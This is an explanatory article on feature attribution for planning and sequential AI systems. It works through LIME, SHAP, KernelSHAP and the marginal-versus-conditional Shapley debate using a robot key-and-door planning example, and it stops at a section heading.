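# Explaining sequential and planning models: feature attribution, its independence assumptions and the alternatives

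## Planning, sequential decisions and feature attribution: the basics

Feature attribution methods explain a single output of a machine-learning model by giving each input variable, or *feature*, a number for its share of that output. The two best-known methods are LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, 2016) and SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations, 2017). Both suit models that make one prediction at a time, such as a model that predicts the probability of default from a loan application. Systems that plan or act step by step are harder to explain, because the reason for one step often lies in another step.

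A robot has to deliver a parcel behind a locked door. It picks up a key, drives to the door, unlocks it, goes in and delivers the parcel. Someone who watched asks why it fetched the key first. An engineer runs an attribution method on the robot's controller at the moment of unlocking and gets scores of 0.5 for has-key and 0.5 for at-door. The even split is correct, because the controller unlocks the door only when both facts are true. But the question was about fetching the key, which happened earlier, when both facts were still false. *Explainable Planning* (Fox, Long and Magazzeni, 2017) gives the kind of answer a person would accept: "I get the key first so that I can open the door later". This answer includes the order of the actions and the purpose of getting the key, which the scores leave out.

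### The planning task

Automated planning is the branch of AI that computes sequences of actions to reach a goal. Borrajo and Veloso (2024), in *Intelligent Execution through Plan Analysis*, define a classical planning task by four sets: the possible facts F, the available actions A, the facts I that hold at the start, and the goal facts G that the plan has to bring about. Each action has *preconditions*, facts that must be true before the action can occur, and *effects*, facts that it makes true or false. Each action also has a cost, which is one by default.

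A state is simply the set of facts that are true at some moment. In the notation of Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024), in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, an action a is possible in state s if pre(a) ⊆ s, and it then produces the state

(s \ dels(a)) ∪ adds(a),

that is, the old state minus the facts the action deletes, plus those it adds. A *plan* is a sequence of actions that leads from the initial state to a state in which the goal holds. Its cost is the sum of its actions' costs, and it is optimal if no other valid plan costs less.

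Causal links and task decompositions also matter for explanation. A *causal link* is a triple ⟨producer, fact, consumer⟩, where the producer is an action that makes the fact true and the consumer is a later action that needs the fact as a precondition. Hierarchical planning adds abstract tasks, such as "deliver the parcel", that no robot can execute directly. A *task decomposition* replaces an abstract task with a partially ordered set of smaller tasks, and the planner repeats this until only executable actions are left.

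### The robot example in full

The robot carries the parcel from the start. Two facts are true at first: `at-start` (the robot is at its starting place) and `key-at-start` (the key is there too). The goal is to make `delivered` true. Each of the six actions has a cost of 1.

| Action | Preconditions | Makes true | Makes false |
|---|---|---|---|
| pick-up-key | at-start, key-at-start | has-key | key-at-start |
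| go-to-door | at-start | at-door | at-start |
| go-back | at-door | at-start | at-door |
| unlock | has-key, at-door | unlocked | – |
| enter | at-door, unlocked | in-room | at-door |
| deliver | in-room | delivered | – |

The shortest plan has five actions: pick-up-key, go-to-door, unlock, enter, deliver. One of its causal links is ⟨pick-up-key, has-key, unlock⟩. The robot could also drive to the door first, but then it would have to go back for the key and return to the door, which makes seven actions. The answer to "why the key first?" therefore depends on what "first" means. Every plan has the robot pick up the key before unlocking the door, because unlock needs the key, but picking it up before driving to the door is necessary only to keep the plan short.

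The hierarchy has four levels. *Deliver parcel* consists of *get into the room* and then the action deliver. *Get into the room* consists of *open the door* and then enter. *Open the door* consists of *obtain the key*, then go-to-door, then unlock. *Obtain the key* consists of the single action pick-up-key.

Researchers have long used tasks like this. Farama's *Door Key*, part of the MiniGrid collection of small test worlds for learning agents, requires an agent to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a green square. It is hard for classical reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward) because reward is sparse. *Reward Shaping and Action Masking for Compositional Tasks using Behavior Trees* (2026) still uses it, along with a larger version that hides the key in one of six rooms. The agent receives a 7 × 7 patch of the grid with three numbers per cell (147 in total), its direction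 and a line of text stating the mission, rather than facts such as has-key. An attribution method would assign scores to those cells, and a person would still have to work out which of them show that the agent has the key.

### Four things one may want to explain

The question "Why did the system do that?" can be about quite different things. Sreedharan and colleagues divide the field by whether the explanation is for a single decision or for behaviour that results from a sequence of decisions. They mention Shapley values, the game-theoretic rule behind SHAP, under single decisions. A finer division helps for planning and sequential systems.

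| Object | Input | Output | A question about the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sequence model's prediction | A recorded sequence, such as the last 100 sensor readings | One number or label, such as the probability of a successful delivery | Why does the model predict a failure? |
| A policy's action | The current state | An action, or a probability for each action | Why unlock now? |
| A planner's plan | The whole planning task | A sequence of actions | Why does the plan begin with the key? |
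| A language-model agent's run | An instruction, then at each step the history so far | A trajectory of thoughts, tool calls and observations | Which earlier step led the agent to turn back? |

The sequence model is closest to the loan model. *From Features to Actions* (Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues, 2026) counts it as static prediction, y = f(x), even if the network has recurrence or internal loops, as long as it is judged on a single prediction. The order of the readings may matter a great deal to the result, but the prediction does not change the next reading.

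A *policy* is a rule that chooses an action from the current state, and that action affects the policy's next input. Once the robot drives off, for example, its next input is different. In *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Saulières (2025) represents a state as a set of features and a deterministic policy as a map from states to actions, π(s) = a. A classifier has the same form, which is probably why attribution methods carried over so easily. Saulières counts 54 works that explain an agent's choice of action by the importance of state features, 13 of them with SHAP and three with LIME. Only 31 explain the choice by its expected outcomes, such as the states or rewards that the action leads to, as in "so that I can open the door later". Saulières also distinguishes between explaining a single action, a sequence of interactions and the policy in general.

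A planner has a much larger input and output. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) treats the planning algorithm as a map from a planning problem and a desired property to a plan. It distinguishes "why is this action in the plan?" from "why this plan?", which implicitly compares the plan with all others. Attribution is harder to apply here because it needs a number to divide among the features, and a plan is not a number. One could use the cost of the cheapest plan, for instance, but the scores depend on that choice. If the door were unlocked from the start, the robot's cost would fall from 5 to 3. If the key were missing, there would be no plan and so no finite cost to divide.

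The newest of the four is the agent built on a language model, which works through a task by writing out reasoning and calling tools. In *The Why Behind the Action*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe the agent at step t by its history of observations and actions, H_t = (o₀, a₀, o₁, a₁, …, o_t), from which the model produces the next action a_t. They divide the run into ordered components of five types (user message, thought, tool call, observation, memory) and score each for its influence on the final action. *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) sets up the problem similarly, with a method ranking all the components before the target. But it merges a tool call and its result into one component, while Qian and colleagues keep them separate. If the robot's language model calls a door sensor and gets back "locked", the call and the result share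 one score under Chen and colleagues' scheme but get separate scores under Qian and colleagues'.

Chaduvula and colleagues define the success or failure of such runs over the whole trajectory. A run can fail even when each step looked reasonable given the one before.

### What an attribution is

Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, separate attribution from explanation in general. Explanations include examples, rules and counterfactuals ("had the key been elsewhere, …"). Attribution is the narrower problem of splitting a single prediction into contributions, one per feature. The usual form is additive. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, the paper that introduced SHAP, define it by a simple explanation model

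g(z′) = φ₀ + φ₁z′₁ + … + φ_M z′_M.

Here z′ᵢ is 1 if feature i is present and 0 if it is absent, φᵢ is the attribution of feature i, and φ₀ is the starting value with no features present. With all features present, the sum should equal or approximate the model's output. For the robot at the door, the sum is 0 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, where φ₀ = 0 and an output of 1 stands for "unlock".

The main difficulty is treating a feature as absent. A controller needs a value for every fact, so the method has to fill in values for the absent ones. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values by averaging over the likely values of the absent features given the known ones, and offer feature independence as an optional assumption that simplifies the computation. Under that assumption, a method can vary at-start and at-door separately, and so can give the model a state in which the robot is in two places at once.

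Sarpong and Commey point out that most attribution methods compute associations relative to a chosen reference distribution, and that these associations become causal effects only under assumptions about how the data arose. They add that people rarely state these assumptions, and that the assumptions hold even more rarely.

### Correlation, joint requirement, order and hierarchy

"The features are not independent" can mean at least four things in a planning problem, and a method that solves one of these problems may not solve the others.

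*Correlation* is a property of a data set. If we record has-key and at-door before each action of the five-action plan, with 1 for true, has-key is 0, 1, 1, 1, 1 and at-door is 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, which gives a correlation of about 0.41. In the seven-action detour, has-key is 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1 and at-door is 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, and the correlation drops to about 0.17. The lock is the same in both cases, but the robot behaves differently.

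A precondition is a property of the action, and it can differ from what a model has learned. Suppose a policy learns by imitating logs of the five-action plan. The logs contain no example of a robot at the door without the key, so the policy may learn "at a locked door, unlock" and ignore has-key. A faithful attribution for that policy would give at-door 1 and has-key 0. That is useful to know about the policy, but it doesn't mean that unlocking needs no key.

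A *joint requirement* can exist even when the features are uncorrelated. If two separate coin tosses decided whether the robot has the key and whether it stands at the door, the features would be independent, but unlock would still need both. The additive form cannot express this well. With the key alone, g gives 0.5, whereas the controller outputs 0 for a robot that has the key but is not at the door.

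*Order* concerns when things happen. *Machine Reasoning Explainability* (2020) lists, among the questions people ask a planning system, why the agent took an action when it did rather than earlier or later. The answer often can't be recovered from the current state. After pick-up-key and go-to-door, the true facts are has-key and at-door. The same two facts are true after the detour (go-to-door, go-back, pick-up-key, go-to-door), so a method that uses only the current state must return the same scores for both histories. The first order is better because go-to-door makes at-start false, and pick-up-key needs at-start to be true. Borrajo and Veloso call an action a *threat* if it could come between a producer and its consumer and delete the fact they share. Here the initial state supplies at-start and pick-up-key consumes it, so go-to-door is a threat, and doing it first makes go-back necessary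 to restore at-start.

*Hierarchy* concerns what a step is for. *HDDL* (Höller, Behnke and colleagues, 2019), which proposes a common language for hierarchical planning problems, gives a transport example in which the task "deliver" decomposes into four ordered subtasks: get to the package, pick it up, get to its destination, drop it. Driving appears twice, once to fetch the package and once to bring it to its destination, and only the place in the hierarchy distinguishes the two purposes. Similarly, the robot obtains the key to open the door, opens the door to get into the room, and gets into the room to deliver. If the goal changes from delivered to at-door and every initial fact stays the same, the best plan is the single action go-to-door, and the key has no purpose. A policy that has learned only this one delivery does not receive the goal as an input, so an attribution method, which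 can give shares only to inputs, cannot give one to the goal.

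## How LIME and SHAP divide a prediction among features

LIME and SHAP both treat a model as a black box. They feed it many altered versions of one input, record the outputs and condense the results into one number per feature. Both methods are easiest to follow on a model that one can check by hand. Suppose the robot's controller receives three facts, has-key, at-door and light-on (whether the corridor light is on), and outputs 1 for "unlock" by the rule

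f = has-key AND at-door.

The light makes no difference. At the moment to explain, all three facts are true, so f = 1.

### LIME: a linear model fitted around one input

A complicated model may be close to linear near a single input, even if it is far from linear overall. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which is based on this idea. The algorithm has five steps.

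1. Perturb the input. LIME describes the input by components that can be on or off, such as the words of a text or patches of an image. It picks at random how many components to keep, and which, and switches the others off by deleting the words or greying out the patches.
2. Query the model. Each on/off pattern z′ corresponds to a real input z, and LIME records the output f(z).
3. Weight each sample by its closeness to the original input x, using π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²). D is a distance, and the kernel width σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance.
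4. Fit a sparse linear model g that makes the weighted error Σ π(z)·(f(z) − g(z′))² small. To keep g short, LIME first selects K features with the lasso, a regression that pushes weak coefficients to zero, and then refits those K by least squares.
5. Read off the coefficients of g. They are the attributions.

Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to a classifier that sorts newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism". The classifier was right on 94% of held-out posts, but the explanation for one of them consisted largely of words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. The classifier had learned a quirk of the data set that its accuracy did not reveal.

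"Why Should I Trust You?", the paper that introduced LIME, also describes where the method fails. If a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", no selection of patches can explain the label, because the tone is in all of them. If the model is strongly non-linear even close to the input, there may be no faithful linear g, although one can measure how well g fits the samples.

### Where tabular LIME draws each feature separately

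For tables of data, the LIME package samples differently. In *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) analysed its default procedure for numerical features. The procedure divides each feature's range into bins, by default four that each hold a quarter of the training data. To create a new sample, it picks a bin at random separately for each feature, then draws a value within that bin from a truncated bell curve. The linear model's only input for each feature is a 1 if the sampled value is in the same bin as the original value and a 0 otherwise.

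These draws are independent of one another, which Garreau and von Luxburg call "feature-wise independent" sampling. They point out that two features may be highly correlated in the training data but uncorrelated in the samples.

According to the LIME package's documentation, categorical features such as has-key are sampled by their frequencies in the training data instead. If the training data is the log of the five-action plan, the robot has the key in four of the five states and is at the door in two. Because LIME draws each feature separately, the robot is at the door without the key in 2/5 × 1/5 = 8% of samples, or about 400 of the default 5,000, although this state never occurs in the log.

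### LIME on the unlock rule

For a calculation by hand, LIME can use each of the eight on/off combinations once, with equal weights, where "off" means false. Including the light would only duplicate each row, so four rows are enough.

| has-key | at-door | f | fitted g | f − g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 | −1/4 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1/4 | −1/4 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −1/4 | 1/4 |

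Because the combinations are balanced, each least-squares slope is just a difference between two averages. With the key on, f averages 1/2; with the key off, it averages 0. The slope for has-key is therefore 1/2 − 0 = 1/2, and the same holds for at-door. For light-on it is 1/4 − 1/4 = 0. The fitted model must also match the overall average of f, which is 2/8 = 1/4, so the intercept is

1/4 − (1/2 × 1/2) − (1/2 × 1/2) − (0 × 1/2) = −1/4.

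The slopes look right, but the fit is mediocre. At the state LIME is explaining, g gives 3/4 instead of 1, and with neither fact it gives a negative output. The R² score, the share of the variation in f that g accounts for, is 2/3.

The closeness weights change the slopes too. If each fact switched off halves a sample's weight, the slopes for has-key and at-door rise to 2/3 and the intercept falls to −4/9. As the kernel narrows further, both slopes approach 1, because close to the explained state the loss of either fact is enough to stop the robot from unlocking. So has-key can score anything from 0.5 to almost 1 for the same controller, depending on the kernel width. *Regional Explanations* (2026) lists the choice of kernel width among LIME's main difficulties, especially with many features.

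### The Shapley value

SHAP takes its rule for dividing credit from cooperative game theory. A game consists of a set N of n players and a *characteristic function* v, which gives for every subset S the payoff v(S) that its members achieve together. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed a fair share for each player i:

φᵢ = Σ_{S ⊆ N∖{i}} [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ].

The second bracket is what player i adds to the group S, and the first is the weight of that group. An equivalent form lets the players arrive one at a time, in every possible order:

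φᵢ = (1/n!) Σ_π [ v(Pᵢ(π) ∪ {i}) − v(Pᵢ(π)) ],

where π runs over all n! orders and Pᵢ(π) is the set of players who arrive before i. The Shapley value is what a player adds on arrival, averaged over all orders. (These orders are a device for averaging, and have nothing to do with the order of the robot's actions.)

*A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) illustrates the formula with a parliament of 100 members. Parties A and B have 49 seats each and party C has 2. Any two parties can pass a vote together, but none can do so alone, so each has a Shapley value of 1/3 despite the unequal number of seats.

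Shapley proved that his formula is the only one that satisfies four axioms:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to v(N) − v(∅), the difference between the payoff with everyone and the payoff with no one.
- Linearity: if a game is a weighted sum of two others, each player's share is the same weighted sum of that player's shares in the two.
- Symmetry: two players who add the same amount to every group get the same share.
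- Nullity: a player who never adds anything gets zero.

To apply the axioms to the unlock rule, let the three facts be the players, and let v(S) be 1 if S contains both has-key and at-door, and 0 otherwise. Nullity gives light-on a share of 0, symmetry makes the other two shares equal, and efficiency makes the shares add up to 1, so has-key and at-door must each get 1/2. Game theorists call this a unanimity game. Sarpong and Commey explain that such games matter for the proof because every game with v(∅) = 0 is a weighted sum of them, so linearity determines the shares in all other cases.

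### How SHAP turns a model into a game

Treating a model as a game requires a value for every set of known features, but the model has no output when only at-door is known. Lundberg and Lee define this value, v(S), as the model's average output given the known features z_S, and simplify the definition in stages. The remaining features are z_R.

| Stage | v(S) | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | E[f(z) given z_S] | none |
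| Written out | average of f with z_R drawn from p(z_R given z_S) | none |
| First approximation | average of f with z_R drawn from p(z_R) | features are independent |
| Second approximation | f evaluated at z_S and the mean of z_R | the model is also linear |

The first approximation assumes independence by replacing p(z_R given z_S) with p(z_R). In the log of the five-action plan, the robot has the key in both states where it is at the door, so if only at-door is known, the definition gives v = 1. The approximation instead draws has-key from all five states. The robot lacks the key in one of them, so a fifth of the draws put it at the door without the key, which never happens in the log, and v falls to 4/5. The second approximation would replace has-key with its mean of 0.8, a value that the fact never has.

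This requires a weaker independence assumption than tabular LIME does. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022) explain in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* that the usual method fills in all unknown features together from one real data row, so the filled-in values fit each other and can clash only with the known ones. Even so, Goldwasser and Hooker (2023) warn in *Stabilizing Estimates of Shapley Values with Control Variates* that the scores can depend on the model's outputs in regions with very little data. Researchers disagree about whether marginal Shapley values, which use the approximation, or conditional ones, which keep the definition, make the better explanation.

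### KernelSHAP: Shapley values by regression

LIME fits a linear model to on/off patterns, and Shapley values are also the coefficients of such a model. Lundberg and Lee asked whether LIME's regression could produce them. With LIME's own weights it doesn't, and one consequence can be a sum that misses the model's output, as with the 3/4 above. They proved that it does if one drops the penalty for complexity and gives a pattern with s of M features switched on the weight

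π = (M − 1) / [ C(M, s) · s · (M − s) ],

where C(M, s) is the number of ways to choose s features from M. This regression is KernelSHAP. Patterns with few or with many features on weigh most, whereas LIME's weights only fall with distance from the full input. For s = 0 and s = M the weight is infinite, which in practice means that g must match the model exactly with nothing known and with everything known.

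With three features, s = 1 gives 2/(3 × 1 × 2) = 1/3, and s = 2 gives 2/(3 × 2 × 1) = 1/3, so all six remaining patterns count equally. Let "off" again mean false. The exact matches require φ₀ = 0 and shares that add up to 1. If has-key and at-door each get a, then light-on gets 1 − 2a. The six squared errors add up to

2a² + 2(1 − 2a)² + 2(1 − a)²,

whose derivative, 24a − 12, is zero at a = 1/2. The regression thus gives 1/2, 1/2 and 0 again.

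### The same rule with different backgrounds

Computing v(S) requires a source of values for the unknown features, called the *background*. According to the SHAP library's documentation, KernelSHAP simulates a missing feature by inserting its values from a background data set. If this data set is a single row of zeros, missing features are set to zero.

We consider two backgrounds, first one in which all facts are false, and then one in which each fact is an independent fair coin toss. With the coin-toss background, v is 1/4 if neither has-key nor at-door is known, 1/2 if one is, and 1 if both are. The subset formula gives has-key the following share:

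| Facts already known | Weight | Gain from has-key, all-false background | Gain from has-key, fair coins |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/3 | 0 − 0 = 0 | 1/2 − 1/4 = 1/4 |
| at-door | 1/6 | 1 − 0 = 1 | 1 − 1/2 = 1/2 |
| light-on | 1/6 | 0 − 0 = 0 | 1/2 − 1/4 = 1/4 |
| at-door, light-on | 1/3 | 1 − 0 = 1 | 1 − 1/2 = 1/2 |
| Weighted sum | | 1/6 + 1/3 = 1/2 | 1/12 + 1/12 + 1/24 + 1/6 = 3/8 |

At-door gets the same share as has-key by symmetry, and light-on gets 0. The coin-toss shares of 3/8, 3/8 and 0 add up to only 3/4 because the controller unlocks a quarter of the time when it receives random facts, and SHAP divides only the remaining 1 − 1/4 among the features.

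Other backgrounds give other scores.

| Background | Output with nothing known | has-key | at-door | light-on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All facts false | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Key in hand, not at the door | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Independent fair coins | 1/4 | 3/8 | 3/8 | 0 |
| The five logged states | 2/5 | 1/10 | 1/2 | 0 |
| All facts true | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Chen, Covert and colleagues show that the marginal Shapley value for a data set is the average of the values for its single rows. Of the five logged states, the one with neither fact gives has-key 1/2. The other four, two with the robot holding the key at the door and two with it holding the key elsewhere, give has-key 0. The average is (1/2)/5 = 1/10. The key gets little credit because the robot has it in four of the five states.

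The 1/10 therefore comes from comparing this state with a typical moment of the delivery, and the 1/2 from comparing it with a state where nothing is true. Sarpong and Commey make the same point using Integrated Gradients, a method that adds up the model's slopes along a straight line from a baseline to the input. For the product x₁x₂ at (1, 1), it gives (1/2, 1/2) from the baseline (0, 0) and (0, 1) from the baseline (1, 0). They regard each answer as valid for its baseline.

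A background can also be arbitrary without appearing to be. Chen, Covert and colleagues describe a linear model with height, weight and gender as features and a baseline of all zeros. Being male gets a score of zero if male is coded as 0 but −10 if it is coded as 1, even though the model and the person are the same.

A feature's score can differ from the effect of removing that feature. Has-key can score 1/2 even though taking the key away would drop the output from 1 to 0. A score of zero can also have different causes, which can't be told apart from the scores alone. Light-on gets zero because the controller ignores it, whereas has-key gets zero in the second row of the table because the background robot has the key too.

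### Cost, and differences between runs

Computing an exact Shapley value requires v for every subset of features, and n features have 2ⁿ subsets. Three facts have 8 subsets and twenty have about a million, which is roughly the practical limit according to Sarpong and Commey. A Door Key agent receives 147 grid numbers, which have about 1.8 × 10⁴⁴ subsets.

Most programs therefore use sampling. They can draw random orders of the features and average what each feature adds, or run KernelSHAP on a sample of subsets. The SHAP library's KernelSHAP evaluates 2n + 2,048 subsets by default, or 2,342 for the Door Key grid. Since version 0.47, it has also selected ten features by default, so at least 137 of the grid numbers would get a score of zero whatever their influence.

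For models built from decision trees, TreeSHAP uses the branching structure to compute exact Shapley values in time proportional to T·L·D², for T trees with L leaves each and depth D. With 100 trees, 32 leaves per tree and a depth of 5, this takes on the order of 80,000 steps. The formula does not include the number of features. The values are exact only for the chosen characteristic function. One version of TreeSHAP uses a background data set, while another estimates conditional averages from the training data's paths through the trees, and their scores differ when features are correlated.

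Sampling makes the scores vary. Goldwasser and Hooker note that two runs of the same Shapley estimator can even rank the features differently. To reduce this variation, they run the estimator on a simpler approximation of the model, whose true Shapley values they know, and use the error in that estimate to correct the original one. This cut the variance by as much as 90% in some cases.

The most frequent complaint about LIME, according to *Green LIME* (2025), is that its explanations vary between runs. Each run draws new samples and so fits a different linear model, unless the user fixes the random seed. How much the explanations vary depends on the data. *Inpainting Insights* (2026) reports ten LIME runs on each of 100 images, with an average agreement of 0.889 in the ranking of the top ten patches, where 1 is complete agreement. SHAP was almost perfectly repeatable on two of the data sets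 in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026).

Garreau and von Luxburg proved that tabular LIME's coefficients converge to fixed values as the number of samples grows, though slowly if the kernel is narrow. Drawing more samples can therefore reduce the randomness, whereas fixing the random seed only hides it. Neither corrects a badly chosen kernel or background.

### Variants in common use

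Both methods remain standard in 2025 and 2026. Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025), in *Which LIME should I trust?*, counted 21,343 citations of the original LIME paper by January 2025. They group LIME's many variants by the problem each tries to fix: locality, fidelity, interpretability, stability or efficiency. When a paper says only "LIME", it is still reasonable to assume the default tabular version, but the sampling and kernel settings are worth checking.

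*midr* (2025) names the Python library shap as the most widely recognised implementation of SHAP. The library's general explainer offers permutation, partition, tree and linear algorithms, and by default picks one to suit the model. Sarpong and Commey recommend TreeSHAP for tree models and KernelSHAP for arbitrary ones. For neural networks and other differentiable models, they suggest GradientSHAP, an approximation that takes little compute and averages Integrated Gradients over many baselines. In R, the package kernelshap computes exact values for up to eight features and combines exact calculation with sampling for more than eight, while shapr estimates conditional values.

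These programs can return quite different numbers under the name "SHAP value". Chen, Covert and colleagues list 24 algorithms, which differ in how they fill in missing features and how they avoid going through every subset of features.

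## What happens to the scores when features are correlated

Suppose the robot's log records only two moments of each delivery. At the start, the robot has no key and is not at the door. Just before unlocking, it has the key and is at the door. Has-key and at-door are therefore always equal in the log, and each is true half the time. A policy that learns from the log when to unlock would be right on every record whether it used only has-key, only at-door, or both. Marginal and conditional Shapley values score such policies differently because they make different assumptions about one fact when only the other is known.

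### Filling in the missing features

Let x be the state to explain, S the set of known features and R the set of unknown ones. The *marginal* characteristic function fills in the unknown features without regard to the known ones:

v_marg(S) = E[f(x_S, X_R)], with X_R drawn from p(X_R).

The *conditional* characteristic function fills them in from their distribution given the known ones:

v_cond(S) = E[f(x_S, X_R) | X_S = x_S], with X_R drawn from p(X_R | X_S = x_S).

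The rest of the Shapley formula stays the same. Sarpong and Commey note that the two functions agree only when the features are independent.

A method that ignores the known features when drawing the unknown ones can draw the unknown ones together from the same record, as SHAP usually does, or each one separately, as tabular LIME does. For the rule has-key AND at-door, the two choices give different values when no feature is known. Joint draws from the log give v(∅) = 1/2, because half the records have both facts, while separate draws give 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. Each feature's share is then 1/4 with joint draws and 3/8 with separate draws. From here on, "marginal" refers to joint draws.

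### The same policy with two sets of scores

Suppose a policy uses only has-key, so f = 1 if the robot has the key and 0 otherwise. Both facts are true now.

| Facts known | v_marg | v_cond |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| has-key | 1 | 1 |
| at-door | 1/2 | 1 |
| both | 1 | 1 |

With two features there are only two orders of arrival, so the Shapley value of has-key is

φ_key = ½ [v(key) − v(∅)] + ½ [v(both) − v(door)],

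and the formula for at-door swaps the two facts. The marginal values are ½ · ½ + ½ · ½ = 1/2 for has-key and 0 for at-door. The conditional values are ½ · ½ + ½ · 0 = 1/4 for each.

The two methods' scores differ entirely because of the row in which only at-door is known. The marginal method sets at-door to true and draws has-key from the log, so in half the draws it evaluates the policy at the door without the key, a state that never occurs in the log. The conditional method uses only records in which the robot is at the door, and the robot has the key in all of them.

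Other policies fit the log equally well.

| The policy unlocks if the robot | Marginal (key, door) | Conditional (key, door) | At the door without the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| has the key | 1/2, 0 | 1/4, 1/4 | does not unlock |
| is at the door | 0, 1/2 | 1/4, 1/4 | tries to unlock |
| has the key and is at the door | 1/4, 1/4 | 1/4, 1/4 | does not unlock |
| has the key or is at the door | 1/4, 1/4 | 1/4, 1/4 | tries to unlock |

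Conditional values use only the policies' outputs on states from the log. The four policies have identical outputs on those states, so their conditional values are the same. Marginal values distinguish the two policies that read a single fact, but they are the same for the AND policy and the OR policy, even though only the AND policy needs the key.

### The case for marginal values

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) argue for marginal values in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, using the same two-feature case with abstract variables. The function does not depend on its second input, yet the conditional method gives that input a share of 1/4. A non-zero conditional score is therefore not evidence that the model uses the feature.

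Janzing and colleagues explain that this is consistent with the nullity axiom, by which a player who never adds anything gets zero, because the axiom applies to the characteristic function and not to the model. Under v_cond, learning that the robot is at the door raises the expected output from 1/2 to 1, so at-door does add something to the game. The Shapley formula credits it correctly, and Janzing and colleagues object instead to the game itself.

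They also have a causal argument, which depends on separating a feature of the world from the number that someone feeds into the program. An engineer can enter at-door = true into the controller while the robot stands in its charging bay. This doesn't put a key in its gripper. In Judea Pearl's notation, do(X_S = x_S) means that someone sets these variables by intervention instead of merely observing them. If the intervention is on the program's inputs, the other inputs keep their usual joint distribution, and the expected output is

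E[f | do(X_S = x_S)] = E[f(x_S, X_R)],

which is v_marg. Janzing and colleagues conclude that this function, which Lundberg and Lee offered only as an approximation, was the right one all along, and they warn against attempts to improve SHAP by estimating the conditional expectation more accurately.

Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The many Shapley values for model explanation*, add that conditional values are highly sensitive to sparse data. If every record has its own timestamp, for example, the timestamp identifies the record and so determines both has-key and at-door. For the policy that reads only has-key, any one of the three features then raises v from 1/2 to 1, and each gets 1/6. Adding a column that the policy never reads has therefore lowered the score of has-key from 1/4 to 1/6.

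One possible reply is that a feature shouldn't count as unused just because the model ignores it. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) states the axioms for the model f and the data density p together. A feature must then get zero if neither f nor p changes with it. At-door doesn't meet this condition, because changing it alone turns a common state into one with probability zero. So its conditional score of 1/4 violates the nullity axiom for f but not the version for f and p. Whether this score is acceptable depends on whether the explanation is supposed to be about the model alone.

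### The case for conditional values

*Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (Aas, Jullum and Løland, 2019) observes that features in real data are very rarely independent, and argues that KernelSHAP's explanations can therefore be very wrong, even for a simple linear model.

Suppose a linear model predicts bicycle rentals as f = 2 × temperature and ignores the season. Both variables have an average of 0, and when season equals s, the expected temperature is 0.8s. On a day when both variables equal 1, the marginal values are 0 for season and 2 for temperature. The conditional values are 0.8 for season and 1.2 for temperature, because knowing the season alone raises the expected prediction from 0 to 1.6, and season gets half of that increase.

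Aas and colleagues extended KernelSHAP to draw the unknown features from an estimated conditional distribution. They compared it with the original on linear and non-linear models with varying degrees of dependence between features, and their version came closer to the exact conditional Shapley values, which they treated as the true ones. TreeSHAP, which takes some of the dependence into account, could still be highly inaccurate. These simulations test how well each method estimates conditional values, so someone who agrees with Janzing and colleagues could accept every result without changing their mind about which values to use.

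The stronger argument is that the marginal method can evaluate the model on inputs unlike any in the data. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (Frye, Rowat and Feige, 2019) gives an example from census data, where the method can combine "marital status = never married" with "relationship = husband". No person in the data has both values, so training gave the model no examples of how to handle this combination. The model's output may therefore be arbitrary, but it is still included in the average.

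Frye and colleagues trained a neural network on this data to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year, and averaged the Shapley values over many people. Marital status had a larger marginal value than relationship, but their conditional values were equal because the two features are so tightly correlated that either one carries nearly the same information. Both results can be right, since the network may well put more weight on marital status even though someone who knew only the relationship could predict its output just as well.

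### True to the model or true to the data?

In "True to the Model or True to the Data?" (2020), Chen, Janizek, Lundberg and Lee proposed reconciling the two approaches by using marginal values to find out which features the model uses and conditional values to learn about the data from the model.

This works for some questions about the robot. If the position sensor fails and at-door always reads false, the policy behaves as before because it reads only has-key, so the marginal score of 0 for at-door is the right one to use. If an observer instead wants to predict from a single reading whether the robot is about to unlock, either reading will do, and the even conditional split reflects this.

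The reconciliation is less convincing when the question is about states that the log doesn't contain. The marginal method may query the policy on two kinds of these. Some are physically impossible, such as the robot being at its starting place and at the door at the same time, and the policy's output there has no bearing on anything it will ever do. Others are possible but missing from this log, such as the robot being at the door without the key. The seven-action detour passes through that state, and so would a robot that dropped its key on the way. Whether the policy tries to unlock the door there matters a great deal, and only queries outside the log can find out. Conditional values estimated from the log leave out both kinds of state.

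Conditional values are true to the data, so they also reflect accidents in how it was collected. If the corridor light came on whenever the robot reached the door, the light would get the same conditional score as the key, even though the lock works without the light. Neither marginal nor conditional values can be relied on to recover the preconditions of unlock, because marginal values depend on what the policy learned and conditional values depend on what occurred together in the data.

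### How a biased model can hide

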